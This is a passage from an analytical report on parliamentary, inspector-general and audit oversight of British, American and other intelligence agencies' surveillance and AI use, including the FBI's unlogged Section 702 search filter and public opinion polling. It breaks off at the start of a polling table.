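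Privacy International's claims about the law are easier to check, because anyone can read the statutes. It found that the agencies can claim exemptions from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps on AI. For instance, the part of British data protection law that covers the intelligence services limits decisions that a computer makes alone. But the services can set that limit aside where national security requires it, and a minister can certify that it does. The group wants stronger safeguards and outright bans on some uses, especially in automated decision-making. An exemption shows only what an agency could lawfully do, and the agency may hold itself to stricter rules. Anderson was impressed by the ethical work he saw inside the services and hoped they would publish more of it.

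Under the 2024 amendment, each agency must give the Secretary of State an annual report on the low-privacy datasets it holds, and the Secretary of State must tell Parliament's intelligence committee which categories the judges have approved. The amendment does not require anyone to publish either report, or to list the models the agencies have trained on the data.

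## What parliamentary committees found and missed

Because the British public can't inspect the agencies' datasets or models, it relies on Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) to do so. According to the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), the agencies' heads often say that its scrutiny gives them their "licence to operate". If so, people accept work they can't see because they trust legislators who can see it. How far the committees deserve that trust depends on whether they learned of contested programmes before journalists did, whether they objected, and whether anything changed as a result.

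### What the committees can demand

| | Britain's ISC | US intelligence committees | Canada's committee of parliamentarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | Prime minister nominates, Parliament appoints | Party leaders in each house | Prime minister, after consulting other parties |
| Evidence | Can request secret papers but not summon witnesses | Can compel witnesses and documents | Can request secret papers but not summon witnesses |
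| Who can withhold it | Ministers | President can limit the most sensitive briefings to eight leaders | Ministers |
| Who clears public reports | Prime minister | Agencies and president, though the full house can overrule them | Prime minister |
| Say over agencies' budgets | None | Yes | None |
| Staff | 9 posts in 2024–25 | Several dozen per committee | About ten |

The ISC has nine members from both Houses, who elect their own chair. They can normally examine an operation only after it has finished. Gaskarth (2020), in *Accountability and Intelligence*, points out that the committee hears mainly from agency heads, so almost everything it learns about an agency comes through one person with an interest in defending it. Gaskarth also sees some value in this, because agency heads who must explain their decisions to informed outsiders have to think about whether those decisions make sense,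 even if their account is incomplete.

Before the ISC can publish a report, the agencies list the passages they want removed, and the committee asks them to show what harm publication would do. If the committee isn't persuaded and an agency still expects serious damage, the head of that agency must appear before the committee to argue for the cut. The report then goes to the prime minister, who has the final say. Asterisks mark each cut, so readers can see where something is missing.

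The process can take years. The committee finished a report on Iran in November 2023, but the public did not see it until July 2025. In 2019 the government held back the committee's report on Russian interference until after a general election. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, the government apparently did so because of the report's conclusions, not because the text contained secrets.

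American committees have more formal power, because they can issue subpoenas and help set the agencies' budgets. But a president can choose to tell only eight congressional leaders about the most sensitive covert operations, and those leaders usually can't discuss them with their staff. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a similarly restricted briefing on the warrantless wiretapping programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers. The public learned of the programme two years later from *The New York Times*. Either house can vote to publish a secret over the president's objection, but neither has ever done so.

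Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, created in 2017, is formally part of the executive, and its members give up the immunity that normally protects what legislators say in Parliament. It has still told the public things that ministers had not. In 2019 it reported that the Canadian military did a wide range of intelligence work without a statute authorising it, and urged the government to consider passing one.

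### The ISC after Snowden

The ISC's public reports before June 2013 did not describe GCHQ's bulk interception of cables, so outsiders could not tell whether its members had known. The committee cleared GCHQ over PRISM in a statement on 17 July, about six weeks after the first stories. It had examined the intelligence reports GCHQ produced from material requested from the United States, and found that a minister had signed a warrant in every case. It also noted that parts of the law were very general and said it would look into this further.

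The ISC's main finding, that GCHQ had not evaded the warrant rules, still stands, since the Investigatory Powers Tribunal did not find that it had. But the ISC had asked just whether GCHQ was following its secret rules, a natural question for a committee that could read them. Only the campaign groups' lawsuit established that keeping the rules secret was itself unlawful.

In May 2014 the Commons Home Affairs Committee, which has no routine access to secrets, said it did not think the oversight system was effective and that this weakness damaged the agencies' credibility. Gaskarth thinks the Snowden affair exposed a lack of technical knowledge on the ISC, whose members had mostly been junior ministers or academics and could not easily judge what collection software did.

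The ISC did better on its second attempt, an inquiry into privacy and security that it began only after a leak. The inquiry ran for about seventeen months. Its March 2015 report revealed a secret power to use bulk personal datasets and called for a single new surveillance law.

### The senator who could not correct the record

On 12 March 2013, at a public hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," then added, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent the question to Clapper's office a day earlier. His staff later invited the office to correct the answer, but it did not.

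Wyden knew the answer was wrong because the committee had received briefings on the phone-records programme. He had been hinting at the programme for years. In May 2011 he told the Senate that when Americans found out how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in the chamber, but the Senate can punish a member who reveals secrets, for example by removing them from the committee, which would have ended Wyden's access to the information.

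After Snowden's leak, Clapper first told NBC that he had answered in the "least untruthful" way he could in public. He then wrote to the committee that his answer had been clearly erroneous, because he had been thinking of Section 702 and had forgotten about the phone records. The two explanations are hard to reconcile. Snowden later called the testimony his breaking point, but he had first written to a journalist months earlier, so it can't have been the original cause of the leak.

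The case shows that a committee can know about a programme, have a member who persistently objects to it, and still not restrain it. Most of Wyden's colleagues, who could read the same briefings, supported the programme. In October 2013, after the programme had become public, the committee voted 11 to 4 for a bill that would have kept bulk collection and added some limits. The law that ended bulk collection came mainly from the judiciary committees, whose members had less to do with the agencies.

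### The CIA interrogation report

The CIA began holding and interrogating terrorism suspects in secret prisons in 2002. It briefed the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee that year, but did not brief the other members until September 2006, on the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. *The Washington Post* had reported the prisons' existence ten months earlier. The committee began its full investigation only in 2009, after *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations.

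The investigation that followed is probably the most thorough that any legislature has made of a secret programme. Committee staff read more than six million pages of CIA records and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages. In December 2014, after months of argument over redactions, the committee published a 500-page summary. It found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of whom had not met the agency's own standard for detention. It also concluded that brutal methods such as waterboarding had not been an effective way to get intelligence, and that the CIA had repeatedly misled the White House, the Justice Department and Congress about these methods.

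The CIA admitted serious mismanagement but denied setting out to mislead anyone, and maintained that the interrogations had produced useful intelligence. Republican members objected that the staff had not interviewed any CIA officers. The staff had used transcripts of earlier interviews instead, because a criminal investigation was under way. The objection matters less for findings that the CIA told Congress things its own files contradicted, because internal cables are good evidence of that. The cables are weaker evidence of what a prisoner would have said if his interrogators had treated him differently.

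The committee staff investigating the CIA worked on computers that the agency had supplied, in a building it controlled. There they found an internal CIA review that supported many of their criticisms. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the part of the network reserved for the committee to find out how the staff had got the review. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, disclosed the search in a Senate speech that March, and the CIA's director, John Brennan, dismissed the accusation. In July the agency's inspector general confirmed that five employees had improperly gained access, and Brennan apologised. An internal board later recommended no punishment, and the Justice Department did not prosecute anyone.

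By the time the report appeared, Obama had banned the methods by executive order. In June 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 to limit all government interrogators to the techniques in the army's field manual. The limit became law that November, which made it harder for a later president to bring the banned methods back. The committee came too late to restrain the programme, but its work helped to prevent a repeat. No CIA officer faced charges over the interrogations.

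### The British inquiry that ministers cut short

The ISC's first inquiry into the treatment of prisoners was much less thorough. The committee said in 2005 that British intelligence staff had reported actual or possible mistreatment fewer than 15 times in more than 2,000 interviews of detainees in Afghanistan, Iraq and Guantánamo. In June 2018 it published a much fuller account covering 2001 to 2010.

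| What the ISC reported in 2018 | Cases |
|---|---|
| British staff saw others mistreat a detainee | 13 |
| Detainees told British staff of mistreatment | 25 |
| Foreign agencies told British staff of mistreatment | 128 |
| British agencies kept supplying questions or intelligence although they knew of or suspected mistreatment | 232 |

The two reports cover different periods and don't count the same things, but those differences can't explain most of the gap. For the 2005 report, the committee relied largely on what the agencies chose to tell it, whereas for the 2018 report its staff read about 40,000 documents.

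Even the second inquiry was incomplete. The committee wanted to question officers who had been in the field, but Theresa May's government let it hear only from more senior officials. The members decided they could not produce a credible report on those terms, so they ended the inquiry and published what they had. They had learned what happened from documents, but they could not ask the people involved what they had understood at the time or who had told them to carry on.

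The government replaced its guidance on detainees in 2019, and the judge-led office that oversees surveillance checks that the agencies follow the new version. But ministers refused to hold a judge-led public inquiry. In a later report on foreign partnerships, the ISC found that the agencies had significantly improved how they assessed such risks. That report came out more than two years after the committee finished taking evidence.

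### Where committees held the agencies back

Committees have had most success when the government needed Parliament to pass a law. In the 2024 surveillance amendment, for example, the government wanted to let another minister approve spying on legislators whenever the prime minister was "unavailable". The ISC thought this could make an exceptional power routine, and the bill's wording was changed to "unable". No more than five ministers, all familiar with warrants, can now stand in for the prime minister. The committee also asked which public bodies would regain the power to demand people's phone and internet records from companies. Ministers couldn't give a full list, but they added one to the bill after ISC members intervened several times.

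The committee had earlier persuaded the government to limit officials' legal protection. The National Security Bill would have exempted the intelligence services and armed forces from the crime of encouraging or assisting an offence abroad when they were doing their jobs. The government replaced the exemption with a defence, so an officer who is charged has to justify the act. This changes S, the consequences for those responsible, though no case has tested by how much.

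Cases where committees restrained a program in secret are harder to find. The best example is from 2011, when the NSA ended its bulk collection of email records after Wyden and another senator, Mark Udall, pressed it for evidence of the program's value, though the NSA may also have had its own reasons to stop. Other quiet successes may be missing from the public record, which would make the committees look weaker than they are.

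Some of the ISC's positions support Bellaby's worry that legislators with access to secrets adopt the agencies' outlook. The committee has long wanted tougher laws against leaks, and in its 2025 annual report it objected that the two-year maximum sentence is too short and that prosecutors have to prove that some disclosures caused damage. Yet leaks prompted the committee's best work on surveillance. The committee has been far less deferential towards ministers than towards the agencies, especially on matters concerning the committee itself.

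### A committee short of staff

When Parliament widened the ISC's remit in 2013, the government agreed that the committee should have 15.1 full-time staff and £1.84 million a year. By 2024–25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to 9 posts and £1.425 million. The organisations the committee oversees grew over the same period and now spend about £3 billion more a year. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ employed roughly 17,100 people in March 2024, or about 1,900 for each of the committee's posts.

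The Cabinet Office employs the staff of the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees two intelligence units inside the Cabinet Office. In 2013 both sides agreed that this was untenable and put safeguards in place until the committee's office could move out. The committee says that in recent years the Cabinet Office has completely ignored those safeguards and put the committee's staff under "exceptional pressure". In March 2024 the committee voted unanimously to set up an independent office, which would probably need a change in the law.

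The committee's remit has also failed to keep up with changes in government. An agreement with the prime minister lists the organisations it can examine, and governments have hardly changed the list since 2013. Since 2018, however, they have spread security work among ordinary departments, such as those for business and education. In a July 2025 notice, the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) repeated that the failure to update the list broke a promise to Parliament that the committee would oversee "substantively all" security work. The MPs who scrutinise the other departments can't routinely handle classified papers, so in practice nobody in Parliament can check those departments' secret work.

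The committee ceases to exist at each general election until Parliament appoints a new one. In 2024 the gap lasted 200 days, from 30 May to 16 December. The lighter rules on bulk datasets took effect while there was no committee to ask about them.

Relations have since improved. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) describes a meeting on 14 July 2025 with Keir Starmer, then prime minister, as a very positive reset. Such meetings had been annual for two decades until December 2014, and this was the first since then. Starmer promised to explore all options for making the committee independent, and officials agreed to add 15 staff to its original allocation. But when the annual report came out in December 2025, Starmer's formal response, *Intelligence and Security Committee Annual Report 2023 to 2025* (2025), was a four-sentence statement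 that thanked the members and mentioned none of their complaints.

In February 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether it would let the committee summon witnesses and penalise intelligence officials who misled it. The minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in *Intelligence and Security Committee* by praising the committee's work and pointing to the access that the 2013 Act was designed to provide. Asked that April whether the extra staff had arrived and whether ministers had updated the list of organisations, Jarvis answered that officials dealt with the committee "routinely and constructively". By late July a new prime minister had replaced Starmer, whose promises were personal commitments and not law.

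Parliament still trusts the ISC with sensitive judgements. In February 2026 the Commons demanded the government's papers on Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington, and the government refers any cuts it wants to make on national security grounds to the ISC for review. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the executive reviews the committee's redactions. The Cabinet Office's most senior official told the committee's chairman on 5 November that more documents were on their way (Little, 2026).

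### What committees have said about AI

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, is the fullest recent parliamentary study of AI and rights in Britain. The committee of MPs and peers worked on it for more than a year and published it on 14 September. They found that AI systems are often opaque and that people frequently don't know one has affected them, so harm can spread widely before anybody seeks a remedy. Their examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and cameras that recognise faces in public without consent. They called for an AI Act, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

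The committee held ten hearings with academics, campaigners, lawyers, technology companies, regulators and the minister for AI. Its witness list includes no intelligence agency, and it lacks the ISC's routine access to secrets. Its conclusions probably apply more strongly to secret systems, because a prisoner may find out that they have been profiled, while someone GCHQ's software picks out probably won't know. But this is an inference from public uses of AI, and the committee could not test it.

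The ISC could test it but has published very little about it. Its latest annual report mostly discusses how hostile states and criminals use AI to make cyber attacks more numerous and convincing. It also mentions a few of the agencies' own projects. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers, was building a platform that would use machine learning to point analysts to relevant material. A shared research programme gave expertise and an undisclosed sum to the government's AI Taskforce, partly to speed up the use of AI in national security.

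The committee's most relevant inquiry may be one whose report the public can't read. In May 2021 the committee began to examine the agencies' move to cloud computing, which lets them store and process data on a much larger scale and so makes it easier to run large AI models. According to a statement to Parliament (Starmer, 2026, *Intelligence and Security Committee*), the committee delivered a closed report on 5 January and the government sent a closed reply on 6 March. This is a shallow secret in Pozen's sense, because MPs can ask about the report but can't tell whether it criticised anything or whether the government agreed to change.

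The committee will also not automatically be told about all the public datasets that the agencies use to train their models. In 2024 it asked for the full annual list of datasets held under the lighter rules, and proposed that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner should receive it too. Ministers refused, although this would only have meant sending an existing report to two more recipients. The committee instead gets a report that omits individually authorised datasets, which include the more contentious ones. It can ask about these datasets, but only if it knows what to ask for.

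In the United States, the intelligence committees include rules on AI in their annual bills authorising the agencies' work. They question officials about particular systems mostly in closed session, but they can compel an engineer to testify. If British ministers restricted witnesses in an inquiry into AI as they did in the one into detainees, the ISC could question the head of GCHQ about a model but not the people who had trained it.

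## What inspectors general and auditors found

Inspectors general can usually question the people who did the work, which ministers stopped Britain's parliamentary committee from doing. They can also watch staff use their software, so they should be better placed than legislators to examine an AI system. Most of their published work so far concerns simpler software, and the most detailed example is about a menu in an FBI search tool.

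### How a review works

When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to report within 545 days on how well FBI agents followed the rules for searching the collected data, especially when searching for Americans. The resulting report, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), covers the first year after the renewal.

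The inspector general's staff gathered documents from the FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division, whose lawyers check the FBI's searches and report violations to the surveillance court. They interviewed 26 people and attended demonstrations of the search systems. They relied on the division's lawyers to say which searches had broken the rules and did not check individual searches themselves. Those lawyers know the rules best and already audit every search that the FBI labels as a US-person query, but the inspector general's figures could be no more complete than their audits.

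Witnesses can also refuse to talk. Dan Bongino, who became the FBI's deputy director in March 2025, declined a voluntary interview. The deputy director must approve searches about American politicians and journalists. The inspector general did not try to compel him, mainly because Bongino had held the post for only the last few weeks of the year under review.

The department and the FBI then read a draft to correct its facts and decide which passages were secret. The published version calls the FBI's main search system "System 1". In its reply, printed at the end, the FBI declined to follow one of the four recommendations, which was to keep a record of requests that the deputy director turned down. The FBI said this would take extra resources and do nothing for privacy. The inspector general answered that a spreadsheet would be enough, but could not order the FBI to keep one.

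### The search that did not count

RISAA requires written reasons and approval before an FBI agent searches Section 702 data for information about an American, and the Justice Department must audit the search within 180 days. The search must aim to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts suggesting that it will find some, and be no broader than necessary. These safeguards work only if the software detects that a search has taken place.

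System 1 had an "advanced filter" for search results. An agent could choose a case file, or a foreign target's phone number or email address, and see who had been in contact with that target and how often each person appeared. The agent could then pick a name and read that person's messages. If the person was American, the agent had searched for an American's communications, but the FBI regarded the filter as a way of narrowing results it already had. The software therefore asked for no approval or reason and kept no record, so the Justice Department had nothing to audit.

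The filter dated from 2014, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Congress first defined a "query", and first required agencies to record the terms used to search for Americans, in 2018. The FBI added its own rules on written reasons and sensitive searches in 2021 and 2022, and RISAA followed in 2024, but the filter did not change.

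Lawyers from the National Security Division found the problem in August 2024 while visiting an FBI field office. They have no access to System 1, but sometimes watch agents use it. They alerted the surveillance court, and in February 2025 they concluded that using the filter was legally a search, because choosing a name made the system run a new search with that person's account as the search term. The FBI switched the filter off, rebuilt it so that each use would bring up the normal prompts and leave a record, and later switched it back on.

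Nobody could reconstruct what had happened before then. The lawyers thought that if an agent's first search was lawful, "most, but not necessarily all" of the filtered searches that followed would probably have met the legal test. They found nothing to show that agents had used the filter to look up politicians or gather evidence of ordinary crimes, but the system had not kept the records that would have revealed such searches.

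The discovery came four months after the tied House vote on requiring warrants. Legislators on both sides had argued over FBI search totals, almost certainly without knowing that these left out searches made with the filter. The public learned of it more than a year after the lawyers did, when ODNI (2025) released the surveillance court's March 2025 opinion on 12 September, two days before the legal deadline.

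The inspector general's report followed in October. It discussed the filter in the last two pages of its findings, as a matter outside what Congress had asked for, and none of its four recommendations dealt with the filter. It mainly concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be breaking the search rules on a wide scale, but the audits behind that conclusion could not have included filtered searches. The same gap affects the oversight board's finding that 98.5% of the FBI's US-person queries complied with the rules between April and November 2024, because the filter was in use throughout that period. The inspector general warned that one year was too short to show that the FBI's problems were over.

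### The court opinion of March 2026

The surveillance court's opinion of 17 March 2026, which allowed the current year of collection, is still secret. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) summarised reports about it by *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. According to those reports, the FBI had been using a second, similar filtering tool, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and CIA had similar tools too. If so, the 2025 search totals for all three agencies were incomplete. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* had raised the possibility that such tools existed at other agencies before Congress voted that April.

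The court reportedly told the agencies to redesign the tools, but The American Prospect (2026) said it was unclear what this meant while the opinion was secret. Senator Ron Wyden, who had tried to warn the public about the phone-records programme, told the Senate that governments used to work with the court to fix such problems, and cited press reports that the Trump administration was appealing instead (Congressional Record, 16 April 2026).

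Wyden then tried to get the opinion published before Congress voted on renewing the law, but the administration missed the 15 May deadline set by the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders. On 3 June Wyden (2026) told fellow senators in a letter that the opinion described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. He could not describe the abuses in the letter, so he left a classified account in a secure Senate office and urged senators to read it before they voted. He had been in a similar position in 2011, but this time the public knew that the document existed.

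The law also requires the government to publish the court's important opinions within 180 days, in this case by 13 September. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported that the date had passed without publication. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, requested the opinion under freedom of information law in October and sued on 24 November. The legislators then debating whether to renew Section 702 could read the opinion, or at least Wyden's account of it, but their voters could not.

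Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) pointed out that some reporters had confused the opinion with another of Wyden's warnings. For years he has said that the government relies on a secret interpretation of the law that affects Americans' privacy. The public knows even less about that interpretation than about the opinion.

### How serious was it?

The oversight board's staff gave the main reply to the critics in their report of 2 April 2026, where they judged that the privacy risk from the FBI's filter was "likely to have been minimal". Except in rare cases, the filter showed an agent only messages that the first search had already returned, all of which the agent was allowed to read. The post *A new report on section 702 of FISA* on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, also used the report to argue for renewing the law.

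The staff are probably right that the filter rarely gave agents access to messages they could not otherwise have seen. But an agent can't read everything a search returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search on a case file returns 60,000 messages between foreign targets and their contacts. The search doesn't use an American's name, so it needs none of the special approvals. An agent reading 500 messages a day would need about four months to read them all, and might never reach the 80 sent by one American businesswoman. With the filter, the agent could pick her name and have all 80 within seconds. Congress wrote the rules on US-person queries to control picking out one American, and the filter made that easy and invisible to auditors.

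The Brennan Center went too far in describing the FBI's use of the filter as an evasion of RISAA. The tool was ten years old when Congress passed the act, and the published evidence points to neglect rather than a plan to get around the rules. The charge of evasion fits the second tool better, if the press reports are right, because the FBI would have been using it after the Justice Department had ruled on the first. The oversight board's report does not settle that question. It covers procedures that the court approved in 2025, and appeared two weeks after the secret opinion.

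FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that agents might now be running too few searches and missing threats. They blamed the paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment, which some agents called "FISA jail". None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant to do so, but they had heard about such reluctance from colleagues. Neither the FBI nor the inspector general had studied why searches had declined.

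FBI searches about politicians, journalists, religious groups and similarly sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the oversight board. The increase may reflect a few large investigations, better labelling or a real change in whom the FBI looks up, but it isn't possible to tell which from the published figures.

### A count that depends on the software

The law defines a query as the use of a search term to retrieve stored communications. The FBI's software counted queries only when agents used the functions that programmers had set up to record them. When an agent retrieved the same messages another way, the count missed the query with no sign of an error.

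Earlier changes in the FBI's total had similar causes. Until late 2021, FBI searches included Section 702 data unless the agent excluded it. After the bureau reversed that default and began requiring approval for large batches of searches, the yearly total fell from nearly three million, a figure inflated by one cyber investigation, to about 119,000. The counting method also changed. Just Security explains that the older totals counted searches, while the newer ones approximate the number of Americans searched for. By the older method, the 2022 total was about 200,000.

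The FBI's total rose in 2025, but part of that rise could again come from the filter, because the rebuilt tool may have counted filtered searches for the first time. The totals over five years therefore reflect changes in settings, methods and tools as well as in agents' behaviour. Some of the large fall since 2021 is probably real, since agents had to start asking for the data deliberately, but nobody can say how much.

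AI tools will make it harder to count US-person queries. Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarise what a target's contacts have been saying about a shipment of chemicals. The model might read thousands of messages, including Americans', and name three Americans in its answer. A system that counts searches by the names analysts enter would record no US-person query, because the analyst never typed an American's name. An auditor could instead require a record each time an American's messages reach an analyst or a model. That would be more reliable, but the totals would be very large, and the software would have to identify who is American, which agencies often don't know.

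The FBI plans to replace System 1, which staff described to the inspector general as "antiquated" and "clunky". The new system will presumably have new functions, and somebody will have to check each one against the rules. The bureau has also built a tool called Query Assistant, which warns agents when a planned search looks unlawful, and its developers were exploring machine learning to help agents write their justifications. One witness doubted the tool's scoring and worried that agents would rely on it too much. Such software could catch more mistakes than people can, but it would not have caught the filter, because it checks only the searches that agents submit.

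### The Pentagon's AI programmes

The Pentagon inspector general's early work on the US military's Maven programme, which has been running since 2017, was an audit of how officials managed its contracts. Contract audits check whether officials keep track of what suppliers deliver. This matters for a programme that relies on private firms, but it reveals little about how often the software misidentifies a truck as a missile launcher.

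The office's first broad audit of military AI, in 2020, was also about management. It found that the department had not finished setting rules for how its organisations should handle AI, and that military offices and contractors had not consistently protected their AI data with basic security controls such as strong passwords. The office reported on AI governance again in November 2024.

In February 2026 the inspector general published an evaluation of Maven itself. Its one recommendation is classified, so readers know that the inspector general found something worth changing, but not whether it concerned the software's accuracy, the people using it, the supplier or the security of the data. In June 2026 the office followed up on recommendations that the department had not met. Outsiders can use such follow-ups to judge whether officials act on open recommendations. They can't do so for a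 classified one, even if the department reports it as closed, because they don't know what it was.

Congress's committees may read the classified version, but their members can't discuss it in public. A public summary could give the subject of the recommendation, such as testing or training, without revealing how Maven works. The inspector general could ask the department to justify refusing such a small disclosure.

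### Dismissals and shrinking offices

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The law lets a president dismiss them but requires 30 days' notice to Congress and detailed reasons, and Trump gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate them, because the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again.

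The ruling shows that an inspector general has little protection against a president who is prepared to take the criticism. The notice rule gives Congress a month to object, but only if the president follows it, and breaking it led to a lawsuit and an adverse judgment against the administration. The offices kept working after the dismissals and published reviews of the FBI's searches and of Maven, the first of which openly disputed the FBI's reply. It is very hard to tell from outside whether staff have since avoided certain subjects or softened their findings, because there is no public record of reports that were never written.

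The Justice Department's inspector general was not among those dismissed, but he left for another post in mid-2025, and an acting official was running the office when the FBI replied. Acting heads can be as determined as permanent ones, but they have less job security, and the president can choose whom to nominate for the permanent job.

The oversight board was weakened more, because Trump's dismissal of its three Democrats left it unable to vote on reports. In May 2025 a judge found the removal of two of them unlawful, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold. The full board had approved the new study of Section 702 in December 2024, and a policy adopted that October let the staff publish it without a vote. By then Beth Williams, a Republican, was the only member.

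The change in membership affects how the report should be read. In 2023 the board's majority had recommended that the surveillance court approve access to the results of US-person queries, and Williams had dissented. The 2026 study was narrower, asked mainly how the program had changed since 2023, and concluded that Section 702's protections were "robust". It gives detailed and useful facts, including some that the inspector general had left out, such as the year the filter first appeared. But no one was left on the board to write a dissent, so readers could not compare the study's reasoning with an opposing view, as they could with Rachel Brand's dissent when the board condemned the phone-records programme in 2014.

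The FBI's own auditors were also short-staffed. In 2020, after repeated violations, Attorney General William Barr ordered the bureau to set up an internal audit office. During the inspector general's review, the office's national security unit had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. It had found candidates for some of these posts before the new administration froze hiring in January 2025. The FBI then abolished the office's director position and moved the office into another division. The contractors' agreement was due to end in 2026. The inspector general thought the auditors were diligent but recommended that the Justice Department's lawyers keep reviewing every US-person query, partly because the FBI's office could not do it alone.

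In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing to shrink from 94 people to 46 and stop using contractors, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. In 1983 Congress created the post of director of operational test and evaluation, who runs the office, so that someone independent of the buyers would oversee tests under realistic conditions and report the results to legislators. The armed services run their own tests, but they are not independent because they want the weapons.

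Cuts to testing may matter more for AI than for older weapons. Overseers who can't get an explanation from a model have to rely on its error rate, which testers have to measure under warlike conditions. AI systems also change with each new version, so test results can go out of date within months. An inspector general can find that nobody did the tests, but doesn't have the staff or test ranges to do them.

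### Auditors in other countries

The Netherlands has published some of the most specific findings about government algorithms. In 2022 its Court of Audit, which checks public spending, examined nine algorithms used by government bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements. One that failed was a police system for predicting where crimes would happen, whose data the police had not checked for bias. The auditors listed the requirements, named the systems and said which requirements each had failed. They did not audit the intelligence services.

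The same year, the Dutch oversight body for those services reviewed their use of commercial software that searches many online sources at once, including social media. The services had used it under a general power meant for looking things up, and the reviewers thought the tools intruded on privacy enough to need a clearer legal basis. As with the FBI's filter, the law was written for a person doing one search at a time, and the software did much more.

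Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which can see nearly all the secrets of the agencies it checks, reviewed how the border agency used passenger data to select air travellers for closer inspection, partly by automated comparison with patterns that officers had written. The border agency's records were too poor for the reviewers to confirm that all its selections had followed the law. The reviewers also found a risk of discrimination, because some patterns relied on characteristics such as nationality and age. The border agency could not fully justify the patterns, even though people had written them.

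New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence and security reported in March 2024 that the country's signals intelligence agency had hosted a foreign partner's system from 2013 until an equipment failure ended it in 2020. The system could supply intelligence for military operations. The agency had not told its minister about it, and the agency's later leaders did not know it existed. The inspector-general could not establish from the remaining records whether all its uses had been consistent with New Zealand's law and policy, because the agency had not tracked what the partner was doing with it.

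## What surveys and experiments show about public opinion

Inspectors and parliamentary committees act for a public that seldom gets to say what it wants. Surveys are the most direct evidence of public opinion, but pollsters can ask only about activities they have heard of. Most questions about spying or military AI therefore describe general kinds of activity, while an agency may be doing something that no respondent had in mind.

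### British views on the agencies' use of data

*UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025) reports the most detailed British study, carried out for the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The polling firm Savanta interviewed 3,035 adults online between 31 October and 25 November 2024, and another 519 people aged 18 to 24 (Savanta, *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security*, 2025). A panel of 33 citizens also discussed the subject.

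About 61% of respondents said they understood the agencies' work slightly or not at all, and 7% said they understood it a lot, according to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* (2025). Tech Monitor reported that only 15% were fully aware that the agencies can gather information about people in Britain without their knowledge. Even so, support was high, though it depended on the purpose.

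| What the agencies would do with personal data | Support |
|---|---|
| Investigate terrorism and serious crime | 79% |
| Detect foreign governments' spies | 75% |
| Investigate suspected connections to crime | 69% |
| Inform long-term strategy and policy | 52% |
| Share it with commercial organisations | 28% |

People were more willing to let the agencies analyse public social media posts than private messages or medical records, although supporters outnumbered opponents even for identifiable medical data. Support for analysing public posts was 61% among people aged 55 and over and 49% among those aged 18 to 34. Some 28% opposed using personal data to train tools that predict people's behaviour. Computer Weekly reported that one in ten supported this use, but the institute's own announcement put support at 42%.

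Powell and colleagues found that the public does not regard automated processing as inherently less intrusive than processing by people, and cares about accuracy and fairness as much as privacy. Agencies often argue that a computer sorting through messages intrudes less than a person reading them, but given this finding, they can't assume that people will object less if a machine does the work.

People gave high priority to strong oversight but knew very little about existing oversight. Many wrongly believed that hardly anyone checks the agencies, and they were surprised and reassured to learn what officials must do before collecting data. These findings count against the RUSI panel's argument that citizens consent to a set of rules and rely on overseers to enforce them. If 79% support the agencies' work against terrorism and only 15% are fully aware of what the agencies can collect, at least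 64% support that work without being fully aware of this.

The researchers concluded that teaching people about oversight would probably increase their trust. That is plausible, but information can also reduce trust. People grew more concerned when they learned of particular practices, such as the collection of facial recognition data. An agency could gain trust by publicising its safeguards but not its practices, without making the public's acceptance any better informed.

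### American opinion after Snowden

American pollsters began interviewing people the day after the first Verizon story. Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013) reported that 56% of 1,004 adults accepted the NSA's use of secret court orders to track millions of people's phone calls in terrorism investigations. Days later, Gallup found that 37% approved of the federal government compiling phone logs and internet communications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans oppose, Democrats support NSA surveillance, poll says* (2013). Pew then asked several times about the government's collection of phone and internet data "as part of anti-terrorism efforts".

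| Interviews | Pollster | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|
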